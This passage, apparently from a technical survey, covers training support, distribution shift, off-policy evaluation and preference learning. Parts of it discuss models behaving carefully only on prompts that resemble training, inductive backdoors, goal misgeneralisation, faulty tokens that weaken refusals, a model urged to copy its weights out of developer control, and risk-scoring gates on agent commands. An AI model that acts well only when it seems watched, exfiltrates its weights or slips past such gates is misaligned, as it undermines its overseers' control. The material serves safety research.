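The model abandoned the instruction more often after fine-tuning on another model's answers than after reinforcement learning or fine-tuning on its own answers. It still did so when 90% of the fine-tuning data consisted of unrelated instruction-following examples. Abandoning the instruction was also very common when a prompt described two behaviours, a flag chose between them, and the flag always had the same value in fine-tuning.

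Weight decay may explain part of this, since a model can ignore a constant flag without increasing the loss. But weight decay should also erode the model's other unused abilities, and most of those survived. The researchers did not find a general explanation. They chose the settings by hand, so the results don't show how often ordinary fine-tuning has this effect.

In other cases, fine-tuning changes behaviour on the training prompts but has less effect elsewhere. *Model Organisms for Generalization Resistance Under Distribution Shift* explains how this can happen if a model acts like a mixture of policies, each with its own behaviour on different kinds of prompt. Suppose the mixture has three policies:

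| Policy | Share before training | Share after training |
|---|---|---|
| Careful on all prompts | 20% | 40% |
| Careful only on prompts that look like training prompts | 30% | 60% |
| Careless on all prompts | 50% | 0% |

Training that rewards care removes the third policy but can't distinguish the first two. Careful behaviour rises from 50% to 100% on training prompts, but only from 20% to 40% on other prompts. The researchers built such mixtures with supervised fine-tuning and found that reinforcement learning then selected the policies with the highest reward on the training prompts.

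A small repeated detail can be enough to separate the two kinds of prompt. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* describes how a fixed system prompt or a repeated phrase in the fine-tuning data can lead a model to learn a behaviour only for prompts with that detail. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* reports that models can instead extend a behaviour far beyond the narrow data they learned it from. In an earlier example, models that learned to write insecure code also became misaligned on unrelated tasks. A developer can't tell from the fine-tuning loss whether a model has limited a behaviour to certain prompts or extended it to others.

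### Can a model fail competently outside its training distribution?

These results matter for a dispute in AI safety. If the loss does not constrain a model outside its training distribution, the model might behave well throughout training and still pursue a harmful goal in a new situation.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, has argued that this freedom is more limited than it seems. Pursuing a harmful goal effectively takes intelligence, and gradient descent makes a part of a model intelligent only if that part does something on the training distribution, because a part that never runs in training gets no useful updates. A model that fails competently must therefore use machinery that was active in training, so researchers could look for that machinery by studying the model on its training data. Christiano's argument doesn't rule out erratic failures, which need no intelligence.

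The forum discussion *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution* considers the stronger claim that an agent trained with an aligned loss won't act intelligently in situations too unfamiliar for it to be aligned. One reply accepts that the agent's machinery must work in training but denies that the agent must pursue the same goal elsewhere. For example, a warehouse robot might learn to take parcels to the loading door, which happens to be the only red door. It gets constant practice at planning routes, but "go to the loading door" and "go to the red door" fit its training equally well. If someone repaints the doors, the robot may plan a good route to the wrong one. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*, and the discussion cites experiments that produced it in toy environments.

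Another reply is that a model relies on many abstractions, which may stop working at different distances from the training data. The ones its alignment depends on may fail closer to that data than the ones its abilities depend on.

Under-trained tokens provide some evidence on this. They often cause erratic output, such as endless repetition or an unrelated word. But when Tang and colleagues inserted faulty tokens into 1,000 harmful requests per model, the models gave unsafe responses to 23.4% of them. Replacing the tokens with familiar ones reduced this to 6.1%. Another language model graded the responses and agreed with human graders 93% of the time. The faulty tokens seem to have weakened the models' refusals more than their ability to answer. The fine-tuned Qwen models likewise kept most of their abilities while ignoring instructions.

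Both results are evidence against the stronger claim. They are compatible with Christiano's original argument, because the abilities that survived came from earlier training. That argument gives some reason to expect that researchers could find the mechanism behind a competent failure, but it doesn't show that such failures are unlikely.

A participant in the discussion suggests avoiding the problem by shutting a system down when its input looks unfamiliar. The system would compress each input with a network trained on familiar ones, and shut down if the compression lost too much information. This check might stop a factory robot that opens an emergency exit and sees daylight for the first time. But a new machine on the factory floor could resemble the old ones closely enough to pass the check and still lead the robot to pursue the wrong goal.

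### Broadening the training set

Developers can also include the worrying situations in training. *Broadening the training set for alignment* proposes two ways to do this. The first is to add more kinds of decision, such as what to do when a user argues convincingly that the model should copy its weights out of the developer's control, or when the model realises it could influence the people around it to change how the world is run. The second is to vary details that shouldn't affect the decision, such as the setting and the length of the conversation.

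The proposal compares this to teaching a network to recognise forks. A network trained on forks with three and five tines has a good chance of recognising one with four, because four lies between them. A fork with six tines is harder to recognise, and a wooden fork with two tines, seen from below, is harder still. A chatbot that has only practised small tasks would face an even less familiar situation if it had to decide how to run the world.

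Adding such examples gives positive probability only to the situations that developers think of. Whether the training generalizes to other situations depends on what the model learns from the examples. In the language experiments, the model kept following a request for Spanish after fine-tuning on English, French and German, but not after fine-tuning on three varieties of English. This suggests that the examples need to call for clearly different behaviour, though choosing a language is much simpler than deciding whether to evade human control.

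The proposal's author acknowledges its limits. Little research has tested it directly on alignment. It doesn't directly address *mesa-optimisation*, in which a trained model develops an objective that differs from the training objective. It could also backfire if it conflicts with the rest of training. A model that has learned to seek power in most tasks, and then learns to say that it is a helpful assistant that never seeks power, might conclude that the second lesson was false.

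## What breaks when a system acts on, or optimises against, what it has learned?

A *policy* (a rule for choosing actions) affects its own inputs, unlike an apple machine, whose answers don't affect which apple it sees next. If the policy picks an action that nobody tried in a given situation, that pair of situation and action has zero training probability. A new policy therefore changes the test distribution even if the world stays the same.

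Optimisation makes this worse because it favours options whose scores are too high. Suppose a delivery company uses a learned model to score 100 routes. Ten of them occur in the training data, and the model correctly scores each at 0.7. The other 90 are really worth 0.5, and the model's scores for them have independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.2. If the company picked one of these 90 at random, the average error would be zero, but the largest of the 90 errors is about 0.5 on average, so the highest-scoring route scores about 1.0. The company switches to that route and gets 0.5 instead of 0.7, even though the model makes no errors on its training data.

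### Logs that miss an action

In a *contextual bandit*, a system sees a situation, picks one action, and observes the reward for that action only. A film recommender, for example, learns whether a user watched the film it suggested, but not whether she would have watched another. The policy that collected the data is the *logging policy*, π₀.

To estimate the value of a new policy π from the log, analysts often use *inverse-propensity scoring* (IPS), which is importance weighting applied to actions:

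(1/n) Σ π(yᵢ|xᵢ)/π₀(yᵢ|xᵢ) · rᵢ, with the sum running over the n logged records.

Here xᵢ is the situation, yᵢ the action and rᵢ the reward. The estimate is unbiased if the logging policy gives positive probability to every action the new policy might choose.

Suppose the log contains only action 1, which pays 0.4, and the new policy picks actions 1 and 2 equally often. Action 2 pays 0.8, so the true value of the new policy is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6. Every logged record has weight 0.5/1 = 0.5, so IPS gives 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, however long the log is. Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) prove in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that the estimate falls short by exactly the expected reward from the missing actions, here 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

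IPS in effect gives missing actions a reward of zero, so the result depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. Subtracting 1 from every reward doesn't change which policy is best, but it changes which one IPS prefers:

| Policy | True value | IPS estimate | True value, rewards lowered by 1 | IPS estimate, rewards lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
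| Each half the time | 0.6 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −0.3 |
| Always action 2 | 0.8 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

On the original scale, a learner that maximises the estimate always picks action 1, the worse one. On the lowered scale, it always picks action 2. That choice happens to be correct, but the learner would make the same one if action 2 had a reward of −0.9.

Sachdeva and colleagues define the *support divergence* of a policy as the average probability it gives to actions missing from the log. They show that, for some rewards, a learner with unlimited data can still fall short of the best policy by the largest support divergence in its policy class times the full range of rewards. For example, suppose the log contains only action 1, which always has reward 0, while action 2 always has reward 1. IPS then estimates every policy's value as 0, so the learner may stay with action 1 and get 1 less reward than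 the best policy on every decision.

### Three remedies for missing actions

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three ways to learn from such logs:

- **Restrict the actions.** The policy may choose only actions that the logging policy could have chosen in the same situation. This removes the bias, but the policy can never pick a good action that the log lacks. The system also has to consult the old logging policy for every new decision.
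- **Fill in the missing rewards.** The conservative version gives every missing action the lowest possible reward. The regression version predicts the reward from logged actions, so its accuracy depends on how well the regression extrapolates. A common method called *doubly robust* estimation also does this for missing actions.
- **Restrict the policies.** The learner considers only policies whose support divergence is below a chosen limit.

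To restrict the policies, a learner needs to estimate the support divergence. It can use the IPS weights, whose average approaches 1 minus the divergence as the log grows. In the example all the weights are 0.5, so the divergence is 0.5.

The learner can enforce the limit by adding a constant c to every logged reward. On the lowered scale, a policy that picks action 1 with probability s has an estimate of −0.6s, which is highest at s = 0. Adding c changes the estimate to (c − 0.6)s. If c is above 0.6, the learner chooses action 1, which the log covers.

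The experiments used a collection of small images, where an action was a choice of one of ten labels, and credit-card data. Ordinary IPS got worse as more actions were removed from the logs. Restricting the actions also did poorly, probably because it ruled out the best ones. Regression tended to do better than the conservative method. Doubly robust estimation and restricting the policies did well on both datasets, but only restricting the policies kept its performance when the regression model received too few input features, because it doesn't use a regression model.

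With restricted policies, accuracy on the images fell from 88.4% to 84.7% as the share of missing actions rose from 43% to 81%. The paper's table labels these figures as error rates, but they make sense only as accuracies. These images were fairly favourable for extrapolation, because the same label was missing for some images and present for others.

A new policy may also serve different people from those in the log. The log then has to cover their situations as well as the policy's actions. *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for External Validity under a Covariate Shift* (Uehara, Kato and Yasui, 2020) assumes that the density ratios for both situations and actions are bounded.

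### Coverage over many steps

In *offline reinforcement learning*, a system learns to make sequences of decisions from a fixed log. Each action affects the next situation, so one new choice can lead to many situations that the log lacks. If the warehouse robot in a log always turned left at the first junction, the log contains nothing about the junctions on the right. A policy that differs from the old one only at the first junction may never again reach a place that appears in the log.

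Rare routes are a problem too. Suppose the logged robot turned left or right at random at each of ten junctions, so each route had probability 1/1,024. A policy that always turns right takes one of those routes every time, which is 1,024 times as often as the logged robot did.

The *concentrability coefficient* measures this mismatch. If d(s, a) is how often the new policy takes action a in situation s, and μ(s, a) is how often the log contains that pair, the coefficient is

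C(π) = the largest value of d(s, a)/μ(s, a) over all pairs that the policy can reach.

The average error under the new policy is at most C(π) times the average error on the log, by the same density-ratio argument used to bound the test risk. If the policy can reach a pair with zero probability in the log, C(π) is infinite and the bound no longer restricts the error. Here, *coverage* means that C(π) is finite, or below some limit.

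A log might cover every policy or only one good policy. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, describe the requirement to cover every policy as the strongest coverage condition in reinforcement learning. To see why a learner might need it, let V(π) be the true value of a policy and V̂(π) its estimated value. The learner picks the policy π̂ with the highest estimate. For any other policy π,

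V(π) − V(π̂) ≤ [V(π) − V̂(π)] + [V̂(π̂) − V(π̂)],

because V̂(π̂) is at least V̂(π). If the log covers π well, V(π) − V̂(π) is small. But V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) is the amount by which the learner overestimates its own choice. Nobody knows in advance which policy it will choose, so a guarantee has to limit this error for all of them.

### Pessimism about what the log lacks

A pessimistic learner replaces each estimate with a lower limit on the true value. If the limits are valid, the learner cannot overestimate the policy it chooses, so the term V̂(π̂) − V(π̂) is at most zero. The learner's shortfall against another policy π is then at most the gap between π's true value and its lower limit, which is small if the log covers π. The learner therefore does nearly as well as any well-covered policy, even if the log doesn't cover the others.

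Suppose a robot chooses between three routes with rewards between 0 and 1. For routes in the log, the pessimistic score is a lower limit with 95% confidence. For a route with no records, it is 0:

| Route | Trips in the log | True reward | Learned score | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main aisle | 10,000 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| Upper floor | 4 | 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.29 |
| Courtyard | 0 | 0.2 | 0.95 | 0 |

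The log covers the best route, but a robot that maximises the learned score goes through the courtyard and gets 0.2. With pessimistic scores, it takes the main aisle. It would take the main aisle even if the courtyard were really worth 0.95, because the guarantee compares the robot only with policies that the log covers. A robot that can still explore could try the courtyard and learn what it is worth.

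The conservative method of Sachdeva and colleagues applies pessimism to a single decision. When the lowest possible reward is zero, it is identical to ordinary IPS. The estimate of 0.2 in the two-action example is therefore a valid lower limit, though it is far from the true value of 0.6. In their experiments, the conservative method typically did worse than regression, doubly robust estimation and restricting the policies, so pessimism can reduce performance when some of the missing actions are good.

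### When an accurate reward model leads to a bad policy

Often nobody can write down the reward, so engineers train a *reward model* to predict it from human judgements. They then train a policy to get a high predicted reward. Even if the reward model's average error is small, the policy that maximises its score can be very bad.

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's responses in the training data contain invented references. These responses are worth 0, but the reward model scores them at 1. It correctly scores all other responses at 0.9, so its average error over the data is only 0.01. A policy that maximises the score produces only responses with invented references, so its *regret*, the shortfall from the best possible policy, is 0.9.

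Positive coverage does provide a guarantee. Suppose there are finitely many kinds of response, each with probability at least m in the data, and the average absolute error is at most ε:

1. The error on any one kind of response is at most ε/m, since a larger error would by itself push the average above ε.
2. The policy may choose a response whose score is too high by ε/m over one whose score is too low by ε/m.
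3. Its regret is therefore at most 2ε/m.

For any fixed m above zero, the regret goes to zero as the error does, but the error has to be small compared with the probability of the rarest response. With m = 0.01, keeping the regret below 0.1 requires an average error of at most 0.0005. With a million equally common kinds of response, the average error must be at most 0.00000005. If the average error is 0.01 and we know only that every probability is positive, the regret can still be 0.9, as in the chatbot example. If the invented references never occur in the data, the regret can be 0.9 even when the average error is zero.

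Developers usually add a penalty to keep the policy close to a *reference policy*, π_ref, which is the model before this stage of training. The policy then maximises

average predicted reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where a larger β means a stronger penalty. The best policy multiplies the reference probability of each response by e^(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. If 1% of the reference policy's responses contain invented references, this share rises to 2.7% with β = 0.1 and to 99.6% with β = 0.01. If the reference probability is exactly zero, it stays at zero, because the penalty for any other value is infinite. Under this objective, an unchecked response with a tiny reference probability can therefore be more dangerous than an impossible one.

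Full support in the data may also not be enough to learn a reward from people's comparisons. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) studies a common model in which people compare short clips of behaviour by the total reward in each. It proves that even an infinite, exhaustive set of such comparisons does not always determine the best policies.

For example, suppose a robot loses 0.1 reward for every step until it reaches its goal. Adding 0.2 to the reward for each step raises the total of every five-step clip by 1, so comparisons between such clips stay the same. But the robot now gains 0.1 per step, so it maximises its reward by never reaching the goal. The same work proves that infinite data is enough to identify the best policies under a different model, in which people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour.

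### Preferences between responses

Language models are often trained on comparisons in which people choose the better of two responses to a prompt. The usual *Bradley–Terry model* assumes that the chance of choosing a response depends only on how much its reward exceeds the other's. There are two common ways to use the data:

- **Online methods** train a reward model on the comparisons, then repeatedly sample responses from the current policy and adjust it to raise their predicted reward, with a KL penalty.
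- **Offline methods** train the policy directly on the responses in the dataset, without a separate reward model. The best known is Direct Preference Optimisation (DPO).

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) introduced another offline method, Identity Preference Optimisation (IPO), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They proved that IPO's population loss has a unique minimum if the distribution that supplies the compared responses has the same support as the reference policy and the learner considers only policies with that support.

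They also show that without these conditions, many different policies can minimise the loss. Suppose the reference policy chooses equally among three responses, but the data compare only responses 1 and 2. The loss then depends only on the ratio of the probabilities that the learned policy gives those two responses. If the best ratio is 2 to 1, the policies (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.02, 0.01, 0.97) both minimise the loss. Response 3 can have any probability below 1, and the comparisons contain no information about its quality.

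A softmax language model gives every text a positive probability, so the theorem applies to it only if every text could also appear in the comparisons. Sampling responses from an unmodified softmax model meets this condition. But a real dataset contains only a tiny fraction of the possible texts, so having a unique population minimum helps little in practice.

Small samples cause a separate problem for DPO. If people prefer response A to response B 80% of the time, three comparisons all favour A about half the time. DPO then fits an apparent preference of 100%, which requires an infinite gap in reward, so it pushes B's probability to zero however strong the penalty is. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues confirmed this in an experiment with three responses and one comparison for each pair. DPO always ended up choosing a single response, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when the penalty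 was strong.

### Offline and online methods need different coverage

IPO still doesn't solve the problem of missing responses. Song and colleagues prove that both DPO and IPO can fail badly unless the reference policy covers every policy, meaning that the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) stays below some constant C for all policies, prompts and responses. For any response y, some policy always gives y, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C.

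The failure can occur even if DPO learns the rewards almost perfectly on the responses in the data. DPO treats β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) as the reward of response y, up to a constant for each prompt. Suppose the reference policy gives probability 0.5 to each of two responses, both worth 0, and never gives a third. Consider the policy (0.45, 0.45, 0.1) with β = 0.1:

1. The implied reward of each of the two covered responses is 0.1 × log(0.45/0.5), or about −0.01. The mean squared error is about 0.0001.
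2. The policy gives the third response 10% of the time, although its reference probability is zero.
3. The KL penalty is therefore infinite, and the objective that DPO is meant to maximise equals minus infinity.

The infinite value comes from the penalty and doesn't mean that the third response is harmful. If its reference probability were 10⁻³⁰ instead of zero, the objective would fall by only about 0.66, but C would be at least 10³⁰. Song and colleagues prove that with full coverage, DPO's regret is at most proportional to C times the square root of the mean squared error. With such a large C, this bound would be too large to be useful.

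Online methods need less coverage because they sample from the policy they are training. If that policy starts to give responses that the reference policy would rarely give, the penalty on those samples moves it back towards the reference policy. Song and colleagues show that if the reward model's scores lie between −R and R, the best penalised policy has a KL divergence of at most 2R/β from the reference policy. The reference policy only has to cover policies within that distance, and the regret is proportional to the largest density ratio among them.

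This is a weaker condition, but it can still allow very large errors. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, the best penalised policy can make a response up to e²⁰ (about 485 million) times as likely as the reference policy does. Song and colleagues acknowledge that limiting the KL divergence can still allow exponentially large ratios, so they doubt that covering one good policy is enough for online methods. Earlier work had shown that such coverage can be enough with explicit pessimism, but they think that algorithm needs too much computation to run on language models.

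They also tested a compromise called HyPO, which trains on the same comparisons as DPO but uses samples from the current policy to compute the KL penalty. These samples need no human labels. On a summarisation task, HyPO had a higher win rate, as judged by GPT-4, and stayed closer to the reference policy:

| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from the reference policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
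| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

HyPO's win rate was still lower than that of a fully online method, so coverage may explain only part of the difference. Song and colleagues suggest that a separate reward model might also generalise better. *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL* (Agarwal, Dann and Marinov, 2025) is a later theoretical study of how other choices in offline training affect the result, including the loss, the policy used for normalisation and the policy that supplies the responses.

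### Why offline training sometimes finds better responses

DPO can lower the probability of both the preferred and the rejected response in a training pair. The lost probability moves to other responses, and whether these are better depends on how the model generalises from its training pairs.

In an example adapted from Song and colleagues, three responses have features (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the reward is linear in the features. If the comparisons show that response 2 is worth 4.5 more than response 1, then response 3 must be worth 4.5 more than response 2. A model with this structure can correctly rank response 3 highest even if response 3 never appears in the training data, just as two inputs were enough to determine a linear rule earlier.

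One experiment used 100 artificial responses described by 16 features, with comparisons among only 50 of them. Both DPO and an online method lowered the average probability of the preferred training responses and raised that of the best response, which was not in the data. A second experiment used 500 responses with no shared features, half of them covered by the data. DPO still raised the average probability of the missing responses, although nothing in the data indicated whether they were good. Responses in real language models do share features, but nobody can tell from the comparisons alone whether the reward follows the same pattern in unseen responses.

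### What old records can establish about a changed agent

When a policy takes actions that never appear in the log, the log may still give a range for the policy's value. In the two-action example, suppose we know only that rewards lie between 0 and 1. The half of the decisions that use action 1 contribute 0.2, and the other half contribute between 0 and 0.5. The true value therefore lies between 0.2 and 0.7, and a longer log of action 1 can't narrow this range.

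*AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to companies that want to change an AI agent already in use. In its main example, a second model scores the risk of each command the agent proposes, but the current system runs every command. The company wants to know how often the agent would cause harm if a gate blocked commands above some score.

Suppose the commands in a logged episode have scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate blocks anything above 0.94. The log shows what would happen until the third command. If the gate then ends the episode, the company can count the harm done so far, provided the log records when it happened. If the gate instead refuses the command and lets the agent try again, the agent reads a refusal message. The old system never refused anything, so such a message had zero probability, and the log contains no information about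 what the agent would do next.

Zhao and colleagues state when a log from the old system is enough to determine the harm rate of the changed system. Every input that the change sends to an unchanged part of the system must have had positive probability in the old system, at the same point in the episode. The log must also record the inputs to those parts, the inputs to the change, and whatever counts as harm. If some inputs had zero probability and the agent could respond to them in any way, the log gives only a range for the harm rate.

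They tested two gates of the retrying kind with a log of 7,200 episodes in a sandbox, where harm meant breaking one of a set of declared rules. The gates first blocked a command in 14% and 41% of the episodes. For those episodes, the researchers restored a saved copy of the sandbox and ran the agent from the refusal onwards:

| Gate | Range of harm rates from the log | Estimate after the reruns | Rate in live tests |
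|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.244 to 0.345 | 0.279 | 0.288 |
| 2 | 0.100 to 0.451 | 0.158 | 0.165 |

The approval rule, fixed in advance, required a harm rate of at most 0.25 and a minimum success rate. The log alone wasn't enough to approve or reject either gate, because both harm-rate ranges include 0.25. After the reruns, gate 1 failed the rule and gate 2 passed, as in the live tests.

A company that treated every refusal as the end of the episode would have estimated gate 1's harm rate at about 0.244 and wrongly approved the gate. This is the same error as in IPS, because the company would be counting any harm after a refusal as zero.

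All these results assume that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't react to the gate before it acts. When the agent's prompt announced the gate, even the agent's first input was new, and more episodes ended in a stop than predicted from the old log. The experiments used one family of open-weight models in two simulated environments, so the ranges could be much wider or narrower elsewhere.

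Replacing the model can leave even more outcomes unknown. Zhao and colleagues reran 99 logged episodes with a new model, and it departed from the log in every one, so the old log was not enough to determine how any of these episodes would turn out with the new model.

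## What can be done about inputs that training does not cover?

An engineer can widen the training support to include more inputs with correct labels, or let the system abstain on inputs for which its training does not determine an answer. Widening the support requires more labels and sometimes compromises safety. A system that abstains leaves some inputs unanswered and needs a way to decide which ones.

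### Mixing in random inputs

The simplest way to get full support is to draw a share ε of the training inputs uniformly from the whole input space. If there are N possible inputs, the training distribution becomes

(1 − ε) · P(x) + ε/N,

which is at least ε/N for every input.

If a distribution over 20-bit inputs produces only all zeros and all ones, mixing in the uniform distribution with weight ε = 0.1 gives each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs a probability of at least 0.1/1,048,576, or about 10⁻⁷. Any given input other than those two then appears about once in ten million samples, and a 99% chance of seeing it takes about 48 million. Seeing every input at least once takes about 150 million samples on average. An engineer who can choose which inputs to label would do better to label each one once, which takes only about a million labels. With 40 bits, a given input other than all zeros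 and all ones appears about once in 11 trillion samples.

How much this helps depends on the test distribution. If the test inputs are uniform, the density ratio is at most 1/ε = 10, so a training risk of 0.001 guarantees a test risk of at most 0.01. If the test repeats a single rare input, the ratio is about ten million and the bound is useless.

Structure in the rule can also make random inputs far more useful. If the label depends on only three of the 20 bits, each of the eight combinations of those bits has a probability of at least 1/80. A thousand samples then contain each combination at least 12 times on average, and a learner limited to rules this simple doesn't need to train on the other inputs.

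If the model class is misspecified, the added inputs also change the best predictor on ordinary inputs. The colour-only apple machine predicts 0.5 for green apples in the first orchard. If 10% of its training apples come evenly from all four kinds, its best prediction for green apples rises to 0.52, which is slightly worse for the small green apples that the orchard grows.

### Added inputs need correct labels

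Full support makes the machine's answer for large green apples unique, but the answer is correct only if the labels are. The orchard grows no such apples, so the engineer has to find some elsewhere and taste them. If she labels them all "sour" to save time, the best output becomes 0 instead of 0.7. If she labels them with an older model's predictions, the new model learns to copy those predictions.

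Labels are easy to produce when a program can compute them, as with addition. Uniform sampling is hopeless for photographs even if labels are easy to produce, because there are about 10²³⁶ black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels and nearly all of them look like static.

Engineers therefore often change existing inputs slightly and keep their labels. Adding normally distributed noise to continuous inputs gives their distribution full support, and it made the hundred small networks described earlier agree much more closely on inputs between their two training points. But the original label is still right only if the change doesn't affect the correct answer.

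Suppose apples below 150 grams are always sour and heavier ones are always sweet, and the engineer adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 grams to each recorded weight. Some apples with a noisy weight of 152 grams really weigh less than 150 grams, so they are labeled "sour". If the true weights are spread evenly, the best output at 152 grams is about a 0.66 probability of sweet, but the correct probability for an apple that really weighs 152 grams is 1.

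Adding noise to the training inputs produces some examples beyond the edge of the data, but their labels come from examples inside it. If no training apple weighs more than 200 grams, any noisy weight of 220 grams came from a lighter apple, most likely one close to 200 grams. If apples near 200 grams are sweet, the model learns that 220-gram apples are sweet too, even if apples of that size are actually overripe and sour. It also sees very few such examples, since only about one noisy weight in three million exceeds 220 grams.

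Other kinds of *augmentation* (adding altered copies of training examples) can fail in the same way. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring a left-arrow road sign makes the arrow point right, so the original label is now wrong. An engineer has to know which changes don't affect the correct answer, and this is the same knowledge of symmetries that can replace full support.

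### Noise in image generators

Some generative models add noise because their loss requires full support. These models learn the *score* of the data distribution, which is the gradient of its log density, ∇ log p(x). The score points in the direction where the density rises fastest. To generate an image, a program starts from a random point and repeatedly takes a small step along the score, adding some random noise each time.

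Song and Ermon (2019), in *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution*, describe the problem with learning the score from raw data. *Score matching* trains a network s to minimise

½ E_P[‖s(x) − ∇ log p(x)‖²].

The loss weights each error by the data density, so it doesn't constrain s where there are no data. But generation starts at a random point, usually far from any real image, where s must give good directions.

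Real images make the problem worse, because they seem to lie close to a thin surface within the space of all possible pixel values. The true score is undefined off this surface, where the density is zero. Nobody knows ∇ log p, so in practice score matching minimises an equivalent expression without it:

E_P[sum of the slopes ∂sᵢ/∂xᵢ + ½‖s(x)‖²].

The two expressions are equivalent only under conditions that fail when the data lie on a thin surface. Suppose every data point lies on the horizontal axis of a plane, and the network's vertical output is −c · x₂. This output is zero at every data point, but its slope is −c, so increasing c lowers the loss without limit.

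Song and Ermon trained a network in this way on a standard dataset of small photographs. The loss first fell and then fluctuated. It converged when they added almost invisible noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01 on pixel values between 0 and 1.

Tiny noise gives full support but leaves most of the space nearly empty. In another experiment, the data came from two round, normally distributed clusters centred on (−5, −5) and (5, 5), with 20% of the points in the first. The support is the whole plane, but the density midway between the clusters is nearly 60 billion times lower than at the centre of the larger one. The learned score was accurate only near the clusters. Even with the exact score, the sampling program got the proportions of the clusters wrong. If two clusters don't overlap at all, the score within each doesn't depend on its share of the data, because taking the logarithm turns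 the share into an added constant, which the gradient removes.

Larger noise fills the gaps but blurs the images. Song and Ermon therefore trained one network on many noise levels, with the level as an extra input. Generation starts with the score for the largest noise and gradually moves to the smallest. In the two-cluster experiment, this method sampled from the clusters in the right proportions.

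The added points also come with correct labels, unlike the noisy apple weights. If x̃ is a noisy copy of x and the noise has variance σ², the training target at x̃ is (x − x̃)/σ², which points back to the original. Many originals could have produced the same noisy point, and the average of their targets is exactly the score of the noisy distribution. Many current image generators use diffusion models, which still train on data with many levels of added noise, as the 2019 method did.

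### Random exploration

A system that learns from its own actions can widen the support of its training data by sometimes acting at random. In *ε-greedy* exploration, it takes the action it currently rates highest with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of its K actions uniformly. Every action then has a probability of at least ε/K in every situation the system reaches, so inverse-propensity scoring on data logged this way no longer leaves out any action.

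Some long sequences of actions remain rare. If the warehouse robot uses ε = 0.1 at ten junctions with two exits each, it takes the exit with the lower estimated value with probability 0.05 at each junction. It takes the lower-valued exit at all ten about once in ten trillion trips.

Exploration is much riskier when a mistake is irreversible. Suppose the robot passes the top of a staircase 100 times a day and each time chooses among four directions, one of which leads over the edge. With ε = 0.1, it picks that direction with probability 0.025 on each pass, so it has a 92% chance of falling on the first day. With ε = 0.001, it lasts 40 days on average. With any fixed ε above zero, the robot eventually falls and breaks, and it can then collect no more data.

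Many guarantees for learning by trial and error assume that the learner can recover from any error. Where it can't, engineers can let it explore in a simulator, but the simulator then supplies the labels and may get them wrong. They can also forbid dangerous actions, but those actions then have zero probability in the data again. A robot that assumes untried actions will turn out badly also avoids dangers such as a staircase, but it learns nothing about those actions.

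### Abstaining with a guarantee

A classifier that can abstain consists of a predictor h and a set S of inputs. It uses h to classify inputs in S and rejects the rest. It makes an error only if an input is in S and h misclassifies it. Rejecting every input would avoid all errors, so a useful guarantee also has to limit rejections.

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, introduced such a guarantee, now called *PQ learning* after the two distributions. The learner gets labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and the correct output for each input stays the same. With high probability, it must satisfy

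(probability under P of rejecting) + (probability under Q of accepting and being wrong) ≤ ε.

The guarantee doesn't directly limit rejections under Q, because all the test inputs might lie outside the training support. But the rejection rate under Q exceeds the rate under P by at most the total variation distance between P and Q, which is the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. In the hospital example, 64-year-olds rise from 1% to 5% of patients and those over 65 from 0% to 10%, so the distance is 14%. If ε is 0.01, the model misdiagnoses at most 1% of the second hospital's patients and abstains on at most 15%.

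Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate the idea with a rule that answers "yes" inside an unknown interval and "no" outside it. Suppose the training inputs 4 and 7 have the label "yes", while 2 and 9 have the label "no". The interval certainly contains everything from 4 to 7, but its lower end could be anywhere between 2 and 4, and its upper end anywhere between 7 and 9. If the learner declines to answer only for inputs in those two gaps, it makes no errors on any test set. It can answer for 5.5 even if training never produces inputs between 4 and 7, because all the rules that fit the data agree there. The learner rejects only inputs on which those rules disagree, and these can lie inside or outside the support.

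If every training label is "no", the true interval could lie in any gap between training inputs. Rejecting every gap would reject almost everything, so the learner rejects only the gaps that contain more than ten unlabelled test inputs and answers "no" elsewhere. The true interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most ten errors.

No method can do this for arbitrary test sets without looking at the test inputs. If a model misclassifies even one image, someone can send that image a thousand times. Each copy looks normal by itself, so only the number of copies is suspicious.

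### How the algorithm chooses what to reject

Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm, Rejectron, works for any hypothesis class of limited complexity that contains the true rule:

1. It trains a predictor h that fits all the training examples.
2. It searches the class for another predictor that also fits all of them but disagrees with h on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
3. If they disagree on more than a share ε of the test inputs, it rejects every input on which they disagree and returns to step 2.
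4. Otherwise it stops.

The true rule is one of the candidates in step 2, so if h were wrong on more than a share ε of the test inputs that the algorithm still accepts, the search would find a large disagreement and the algorithm would continue. When it stops, the share of errors on the test set is therefore at most ε. Each round rejects more than a share ε of the test inputs, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. The algorithm never rejects a training example, so it rarely rejects new inputs from the same distribution.

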